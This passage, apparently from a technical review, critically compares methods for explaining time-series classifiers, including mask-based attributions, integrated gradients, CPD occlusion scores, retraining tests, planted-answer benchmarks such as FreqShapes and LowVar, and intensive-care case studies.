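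The table gives results for both kinds of test on the hospital mortality task. The middle column shows how many patients kept their predicted class when zeros replaced the top 20% of readings all at once, and the last column shows CPD for the first 50 readings.

| Method | Predictions kept (lower is better) | CPD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.013 |
| Extrmask | 0.932 | 0.204 |
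| Dynamask | 0.974 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| TimeX++ | 0.987 | 0.027 |

ContraLSP scores best in the middle column and worst in the last. Plain integrated gradients, which predates all the mask methods here, beats them all on CPD.

Another comparison isolates the effect of sign, which integrated gradients scores have and masks lack. When Jang and colleagues ranked readings by absolute size and removed the top 10% together, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they kept the signs, so that the removed readings all pushed the prediction the same way, only 85.5% stayed the same, a better result than Extrmask's 93.0%. The attributions were identical in both cases, so changing the removal order alone put integrated gradients ahead of Extrmask, which had looked much stronger. On CPD, however, the signed ranking did worse than the unsigned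 one, 0.248 against 0.342.

CPD runs f on another altered series at each of the K steps and adds up the absolute changes in output. If f's output jumps up and down on unfamiliar series, every jump adds to CPD and none of them cancel. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method could inflate its score by deliberately alternating readings with opposite signs, and they ask users not to order readings that way. An attribution could get a similar benefit by accident if removing its top readings happened to make f erratic.

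### Does CPD depend on the replacement?

The verdict depends on how readings are removed. The next table gives CPD on the hospital data when 10% of the readings are replaced with either averages or zeros.

| Method | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.017 | 0.074 |
| ContraLSP | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| Extrmask | 0.154 | 0.305 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.243 | 0.549 |
| TIMING | 0.250 | 0.597 |

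Replacing removed readings with zeros instead of averages more than doubles the score of integrated gradients but hardly changes ContraLSP's. ContraLSP does better than TimeX++ with averages but worse with zeros. The zeros test also favors integrated gradients, because that method's path starts from a series of zeros.

The main finding, that integrated gradients beats Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++, still holds whether removed readings are replaced with averages or zeros, both on the hospital data and on five other real datasets. On two of those five, Wafer and Freezer, the two replacements give identical scores for every method, presumably because each series already averages zero. Only the other four of the six datasets therefore test whether the choice of replacement matters.

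The evidence for TIMING, Jang and colleagues' new method, depends more on how readings are removed. TIMING modifies integrated gradients by keeping randomly chosen segments of the series at their real values while it scales the other readings up from zero. This should keep the intermediate series closer to real data and include some cases in which the usual relation between neighbouring readings breaks down. On the hospital data, when averages replace the removed readings, TIMING's lead over integrated gradients is 0.007, well within the standard error of 0.015. With zeros, the lead is 0.048, with standard errors of almost 0.04. On Boiler, TIMING shows a large gain under both replacements, scoring 1.259 against 0.759 with averages and 1.578 against 0.752 with zeros. Jang and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer out-of-distribution inputs, but higher CPD is only indirect evidence for that.

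The weak results of the mask methods may also reflect how they were run. On the hidden Markov data, Jang and colleagues report an AUR of 0.012 for Extrmask, whereas two earlier groups found 0.78 and 0.77. An AUR that low means the masks were almost blank, as in Enguehard's own trials with a small penalty on the replacements. A better setting might have raised Extrmask's CPD on that dataset. Ties could also be a problem, because if hundreds of ContraLSP's clipped mask values equal 1, the first 50 readings are removed in an arbitrary order.

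On Switch-Feature, where the important readings are known, CPD ranks the methods differently from the answer key. Extrmask and ContraLSP have AUPs of 0.98 and 0.97, against 0.92 for integrated gradients, and their AURs are much higher. But their CPDs are only 0.17 and 0.16, against 0.20 for integrated gradients. Jang and colleagues infer that the mask methods match the key better but explain the model less well. The key and CPD also measure different things. The key marks one variable at every time step, even where its value is close to zero and replacing it with zero would change nothing. CPD is higher when an attribution puts the largest effects first. An explanation could correctly identify the variables f uses and still get a mediocre CPD.

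### Retraining on the masked data

Retraining avoids evaluating f on unfamiliar inputs, because a new model learns from the masked data. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019. According to Poolpol and colleagues, Hooker's team removed the features that each attribution ranked highest, retrained the model on the altered images, and found that several attribution methods performed about as well as random rankings.

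Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLIVER*, ran the reverse version on time series. TimeSliver is a classifier that produces its own importance score for each time step. To compare its scores with other attributions, they kept the top-ranked share u of time steps, set the rest to zero in both the training and test data, and retrained. They repeated this for growing values of u, averaged the accuracy over four types of network, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against u. The table gives the area for the first fifth of the time steps, out of a possible 20.

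| Ranking from | Sleep recordings | Engine sensor | Animal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | 14.5 | 15.0 | 11.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.2 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| TimeX++ | 11.8 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Random order | 9.3 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

Integrated gradients almost ties for first place on two datasets and does worse than a random order on the third. Retraining doesn't remove the dependence on replacement values either. Pandey and colleagues note, citing Hooker's work, that how well a network trains on partly masked data depends on whether zeros or estimated values fill the gaps. They average over four networks to make the comparison fairer, but they train all four on data with the gaps filled by zeros.

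The more basic difference is that retraining measures a property of the data, namely whether some model could predict the label from the remaining readings, whereas an explanation of f is supposed to identify what f used. If two sensors always agree and f reads only the first, an explanation that marks the second is wrong about f. It still passes, because a new model trained on the second sensor alone would be just as accurate as f. In the version that removes the top readings, the correct explanation fails, because a new model can use the second sensor instead. Retraining is the right test for deciding which sensors to keep in a hospital or a factory, but it could be badly misleading for checking whether f relies on a faulty sensor.

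Retraining can also reintroduce signalling, since the new model can learn to infer the class from the positions of the zeros. This may have happened in the sleep results, where accuracy dropped sharply when the last masked time steps were restored. Pandey and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that some time steps push the model away from the right class. They may be right, but accuracy would also fall if the masks had been conveying information about the class, because that information disappears when nothing is masked. Setting every kept reading to the same constant and retraining again would help separate the two explanations, since any accuracy above chance would then have to come from the positions alone.

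## When have mask explanations misled, and when have they held up?

Occlusion tests share a weakness with the methods they are used to evaluate, because the results of both depend on how readings are removed. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating artificial data in which they know which readings matter, then checking whether those readings are the ones an explanation highlights.

### Benchmarks with planted answers

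Queen and colleagues built four such datasets to test TimeX, and later papers have reused them. Each series starts as background noise, and the generator inserts a pattern that determines which of four classes the series belongs to.

- **FreqShapes** has one variable and 50 time steps. Spikes point up or down and recur every 10 or every 17 steps. The answer is the location of the spikes.
- **SeqComb-UV** has one variable and 200 time steps. It contains two rises, two falls, one of each, or neither, and each rise or fall lasts 10 to 20 steps. **SeqComb-MV** spreads the same patterns over four variables.
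- **LowVar** has two variables and 200 time steps. In one stretch of one variable, nearly constant readings replace the noise. The class depends on which variable contains the stretch and whether its level is 1.5 or −1.5.

A fifth benchmark uses one-second windows from the electrocardiograms of 47 people. The model separates normal heartbeats from two kinds of bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal on one side of the heart. The correct explanation is the QRS complex, because doctors rely on it to diagnose both kinds.

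The table shows the scores that Zheng and colleagues published in August 2026 for explanations of transformer classifiers.

| Dataset | Dynamask, AUP / AUR | Dynamask, AUPRC | Integrated gradients, AUPRC | TimeX, AUPRC | TimeX++, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.295 / 0.504 | 0.220 | 0.752 | 0.832 | 0.891 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.878 / 0.103 | 0.442 | 0.576 | 0.712 | 0.847 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.548 / 0.195 | 0.314 | 0.330 | 0.688 | 0.759 |
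| LowVar | 0.164 / 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.525 / 0.108 | 0.328 | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.660 |

After rounding, these scores match the 2024 scores from Liu and colleagues, and every column except the last is unchanged from the 2023 TimeX paper. Three years of tables therefore rely on one set of Dynamask runs, which is weak evidence given how much Dynamask's precision on the hidden Markov data varied between research groups.

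AUPRC also isn't comparable across datasets, because a random ranking scores about as high as the share of readings that matter. That share averages 15% on SeqComb-UV and about 4% on SeqComb-MV, and is also about 4% on LowVar if the decisive stretch is as long as a SeqComb rise. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with (AUPRC − share) / (1 − share). On that scale Dynamask scores 0.34 on SeqComb-UV, 0.29 on SeqComb-MV and 0.11 on LowVar, so it does about equally well on the two SeqComb datasets and much worse on LowVar.

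On SeqComb-UV, most of what Dynamask marks belongs to the planted pattern, but the average planted reading scores only 0.10. In plotted examples, Queen and colleagues found that Dynamask seemed to miss some of the rises and falls. The model's prediction may not have required them. Every training series with a rise also contains a second rise or a fall, so the model was never trained on a lone rise and might well classify one as "two rises". A mask that keeps only one of two rises would then meet its objective.

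On FreqShapes, Dynamask's main problem is precision. Its AUPRC was 0.220, about the same as TimeX++ scored (0.225) when its loss omitted the only term that involves the model. Local averages may be partly responsible because they change the ordinary readings next to a spike, as in the single-spike alarm. A mask may therefore have to keep those readings to stop the spike from spreading.

### Why does Dynamask fail on LowVar?

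The likely reason is that a local average stays close to the values it replaces in the decisive stretch. Suppose the stretch has 15 readings close to 1.5 and the moving average reaches two readings to either side (W = 2). For the 11 readings in the middle, every value in the window comes from the stretch, so the replacement is also about 1.5. Even if the mask is zero everywhere, the model still receives a flat stretch near the original level on the same variable, and it may well return the original class. The steady heart rate of 140 showed the same problem.

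Masking has more effect on the background. Averaging five independent readings reduces their standard deviation to 45% of its original size, so masked noise starts to resemble a low-variance stretch. To preserve the prediction, a mask may have to keep the noise outside the stretch, where every marked reading is a mistake according to the answer key. The area penalty makes this worse by pushing a set share of mask values towards 1, even if the prediction depends on none of those readings.

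Zeros would work better here. A run of zeros is also flat, but it is halfway between 1.5 and −1.5, so it favours neither level. On LowVar, integrated gradients, which uses zero as its baseline, scores 0.869, and TimeX++, which pulls masked readings towards the dataset average, scores 0.947.

These scores are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. Integrated gradients also beats Dynamask by a wide margin on FreqShapes, where the explanation doesn't apply because an average doesn't imitate a spike. The explanation also assumes that the averaging window is shorter than the stretch, since an average over the whole series would remove the stretch's level. Running Dynamask on LowVar with zeros instead of averages, and changing nothing else, would test the explanation directly.

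### Does the model use the planted answer?

Liu and colleagues aim to explain the model's output, but they score explanations against the rule that generated the true label. On the synthetic data, this mismatch affects recall more than precision. Queen and colleagues designed the series without shortcuts, so an accurate model must use at least part of the planted pattern, but it needn't use all of it. In FreqShapes, for example, two neighbouring spikes are enough to reveal the direction and the spacing. Because the patterns contain redundant information, Queen and colleagues treat recall as less important than precision.

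Precision is also open to doubt on the electrocardiograms. Bundle branch block usually changes the T wave, the slower wave after the QRS complex, so a network could rely partly on the T wave. A mask that correctly highlighted it would then score lower on precision.

A method can also match the ground-truth annotations while making little use of the model. TimeX++ still reached 0.621 on the electrocardiograms when its loss left out the model's predictions. *CoLaX* now has the highest AUPRC on this benchmark, 0.741, ahead of 0.723 for *ShapeX* (2025), a related method that looks for short recurring patterns. CoLaX runs the model to score candidate segments, but it finds those candidates with a separate network trained to classify the series. Part of its score may therefore reflect how well that network finds patterns in the data.

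Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, make a related distinction between what a model encodes and why it makes a prediction, since a network can represent features that it doesn't use. They first define an explanation as faithful if someone can predict the model's output from it. They also require that changing part of the explanation has the right effect on the prediction, which matters because a signalling mask would pass the first test. Their method rebuilds each series from a small number of learned patterns, alters one pattern and runs the model on the result. They prove that it ranks the effects of such changes correctly if the model's outputs on the altered series are close enough to those for the true counterfactuals. An analyst would struggle to check that condition on real data.

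Checking an explanation is easier on artificial data because the experimenter controls the generator. They can produce two LowVar series that differ only in the level of the flat stretch and see whether the model's prediction changes. Both series would be in-distribution.

### Redundant evidence and TimePNS

When several parts of a series carry the same evidence, a preservation mask can keep one and drop the others. TimePNS, which Ma and colleagues introduced in July 2026, tries to add necessity to the objective. It starts from three probabilities that Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes. For a given binary mask, it uses two altered series: one keeps the marked readings and replaces the rest with random values, and the other replaces the marked readings and keeps the rest.

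- The **probability of sufficiency (PS)** is the chance that keeping the marked readings preserves the class, given that replacing them changes it.
- The **probability of necessity (PN)** is the chance that replacing the marked readings changes the class, given that keeping them preserves it.
- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS)** is the chance that keeping them preserves the class and replacing them changes it.

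In the two-spike alarm example, the readings are (1, 5, 1, 1, 5, 1), and we assume that replacement values never exceed 4. If the mask marks one spike, the alarm stays on whether that spike is kept or replaced, so PN and PNS are both 0. PS is undefined because its condition never occurs. If the mask marks both spikes, all three probabilities are 1. PNS therefore favours marking both spikes over marking one, unlike the preservation objective. But PNS is also 1 for a mask that marks all six readings, so the method still needs a penalty on mask size.

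The result also depends on the replacements. If each replacement has a 10% chance of exceeding 4, replacing both spikes turns the alarm off with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so PNS falls to 0.81.

Ma and colleagues fill the gaps with the usual independent Gaussian noise. Keeping the marked readings puts noise only outside the mask, and replacing them puts noise only inside it. For a fixed series and mask, the two outcomes are therefore independent, so the definitions' "given that" conditions have no effect and PNS equals PS times PN. The definitions still have the out-of-distribution problem of noise padding.

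Ma and colleagues try to avoid it during training, which has two stages. The first stage fits an explainer like the one in TimeX++, but feeds the noise-padded series directly to the model, without a generator. An autoencoder also learns to convert each series into hidden factors and back, while other networks learn how those factors affect one another over time. The second stage changes one factor at one time step, estimates the later effects, rebuilds the series and measures how far the model's probability for the original class drops. It then uses these drops to revise the mask.

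For example, suppose a factor follows

z_t = 0.8 · z_{t−1} + e_t

where e_t is the part that the past doesn't predict. Lowering z by 10 at one step, with the later values of e held fixed, lowers it by 8 at the next step and by 6.4 at the one after. An ordinary mask would change only the first value and leave an abrupt dip.

The rebuilt series should be more realistic, but the score can now give credit to steps the model ignores. If the model uses only the third step, changing the first step still changes the output because it changes the 6.4, so the first step gets credit. Janzing and colleagues raised this objection to on-manifold attribution.

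Changing one factor at a time also misses the redundancy in the alarm example. If each spike has its own factor and neither affects the other, changing either factor alone leaves the alarm on. Both get a necessity score of 0, even though the pair has a PNS of 1 under the definition. A revision guided by these scores could remove both spikes from the explanation.

The table compares AUPRC on the three planted-answer datasets that Ma and colleagues used.

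| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimePNS | 0.857 | 0.746 | 0.919 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| TimeX++, reported by Ma and colleagues | 0.829 | 0.666 | 0.896 |
| TimeX++, reported by Liu and colleagues | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.947 |

TimePNS leads on all three datasets with Ma and colleagues' figures for TimeX++, but trails on all three with the original figures. Its AUR on SeqComb-MV is 0.316, compared with 0.387 for TimeX, so it doesn't recover more of the planted pattern than TimeX does on that dataset.

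Ma and colleagues also ran a useful test on real data that compares methods only where they disagree. They took the top quarter of readings from TimePNS and from another method, then replaced the readings that appeared in only one of the two sets. Replacing the readings found only in the TimePNS set usually changed the prediction more, and TimePNS had the higher win rate in five of six comparisons. The replacement values are noise from the training data's distribution, so the test favours masks fitted with similar noise.

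A mask that is sufficient to preserve a prediction can still be badly misleading, as one brain recording from the Epilepsy dataset shows. TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS each marked half of the time steps, and each half was enough to preserve the prediction. Replacing the marked half lowered the model's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. Someone shown the TimeX mask would probably have assumed that the marked half mattered more than the other half, even though the model didn't need it.

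This is a single recording, picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur. The drop of 0.001 could mean that the other half contained the same evidence, or that the noise looked like the predicted class. Replacing the whole recording with noise would help to distinguish the two, because if the model still predicted the same class, the noise alone would be enough to produce that prediction.

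### Masks in intensive care

Yadav and Subbian (2025) give the most favourable assessment of mask methods on real data in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*. They explained a network that predicts every five minutes, using only the readings so far, whether an intensive-care patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. A seven-day stay has 2,016 time steps with 231 variables each, or 465,696 readings. The network was trained on 23,643 stays and reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.68 on new patients, against 0.35 for a standard transformer.

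Yadav and Subbian applied 14 attribution methods and inspected the heatmaps for two patients. They chose patients with complete seven-day records and more than one period of circulatory failure. Most of the gradient and simple replacement methods produce a separate map for each prediction. Maps for predictions five minutes apart differed greatly, although Yadav and Subbian expected the patient's condition to have barely changed. The gradient maps also assigned most importance to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones. FIT's scores changed abruptly from step to step.

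The maps from Dynamask and Extrmask were smoother, and their scores rose before or close to the onset of failure. Yadav and Subbian describe the variance over time as "significantly lower", but report no figure for it and no numerical measure of attribution quality.

Smoothness is weak evidence in Dynamask's favour because its loss penalises jumps in the mask. Dynamask would tend to produce smooth masks even for a model whose use of the readings changed abruptly. Abrupt changes in importance can also be correct. The study's definition of circulatory failure includes a lactate level above 2 mmol/L, so a new result of 2.1 could reasonably become important as soon as it arrives. Extrmask has no jump penalty, so its smoothness is slightly stronger evidence.

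The comparison's setup also favoured both mask methods. Each fits one mask to the whole stay, so it cannot produce different maps for neighbouring predictions. A fair comparison would fit separate masks to the predictions at steps 199 and 200.

The rise in scores towards onset is more encouraging, because the predicted risk presumably rises then too, and a mask has to keep the readings that produce that rise. But the scores could also rise just because a deteriorating patient's readings vary more, so replacing them with a local average distorts them more. Even scores that pick out the right times may pick out the wrong variables, as Ismail and colleagues' synthetic tests showed.

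One of Yadav and Subbian's criticisms of the other methods also looks doubtful. They report that occlusion maps for a given time included nonzero scores for later readings. Their network can't use later readings, so replacing them can't change the earlier prediction, and their scores should be zero. The nonzero scores probably come from how the software combined or indexed the predictions.

Yadav and Subbian recommend using these explanations to develop and debug models, not to make bedside decisions. That limit seems about right, because their evidence comes from two patients and there was no known correct answer to check the explanations against.

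Liu and colleagues' flood study in Florida provides similar support. TimeX++ marked high water levels, open gates and rainfall, all of which plausibly contribute to flooding at the station studied. This doesn't show that the network used all of them, though marking irrelevant variables would have been a warning sign.

### What separates the good cases from the bad?

Masks are easiest to trust when the evidence is in a few readings whose meaning doesn't depend on the rest of the series. Four datasets built from short recurring patterns show how masks perform when this isn't the case. In MCC-E and MTC-E, identical patterns occur in different long-range contexts. The table gives the AUPRC that *CoLaX* reports for explanations of transformer classifiers.

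| Method | MCC-H | MCC-E | MTC-H | MTC-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.310 | 0.147 |
| Dynamask | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.260 | 0.139 |
| TimeX | 0.444 | 0.369 | 0.380 | 0.248 |
| TimeX++ | 0.639 | 0.368 | 0.390 | 0.242 |

Every method does worse on the E version of each pair. *ShapeX* reports similar Dynamask scores for a recurrent network, from 0.124 to 0.418, so the weakness isn't specific to transformers. Integrated gradients ranked the readings better than Dynamask on all four datasets with both kinds of network. It also did so on Queen and colleagues' five benchmarks.

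CoLaX scores 0.933 on MCC-E, but only 0.290 without the part that represents the whole series. On MCC-H, removing that part lowers its score only from 0.977 to 0.902. Context clearly matters, although the answer key may be too narrow. If a long trend determines what a short pattern means, the trend is also evidence, and a mask that marks it is right about the model even if the answer key includes only the short pattern.

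Some models may not rely on particular time steps. *timeXplain* warns that if a model works with frequencies, the stretches of time that an explanation marks may be artefacts. A classifier that detects a steady hum uses the whole recording, and cutting out any piece both removes evidence and changes the frequencies.

Redundancy does less harm when the user wants only one sufficient reason for a prediction. It becomes dangerous when someone treats the unmarked readings as irrelevant and concludes, for example, that the model doesn't depend on a faulty sensor.

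The replacement may also resemble one of the classes, and a class may be recognisable by what is missing. Experiments by Baer and colleagues suggest that these two problems can occur together. The researchers generated noise series of 150 steps and added one shape to each: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. In half of the datasets, the shape was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other half, it lasted 60 steps in class 1 and 30 in class 0. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion on two kinds of network.

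On seven of the eight datasets, the attributions located the shape better in class 1. The occlusion tests and the planted answers often gave different results for which class had the better explanations, and their scores correlated only weakly.

A likely reason is that a network can learn to look for the stronger or longer shape and assign everything else to class 0. In the datasets with different lengths, the evidence for class 0 would then include the ordinary noise after the shape ends, which is labelled irrelevant in the answer key. Replacing the shape with zeros or fresh noise would move a class 1 series towards class 0. Doing the same to a class 0 series would leave no shape, and the network might still return class 0. Baer and colleagues didn't test learned masks, but the same asymmetry would affect a mask fitted with zeros or noise.

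The standard benchmarks largely exclude such cases. Queen and colleagues scored only the abnormal heartbeats, because the normal class represents "negative information" that may be harder to locate. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about explanations of "normal" or "no alarm" predictions, which are often the most common ones in monitoring. In the intensive-care data, more than 95% of the labels were negative.
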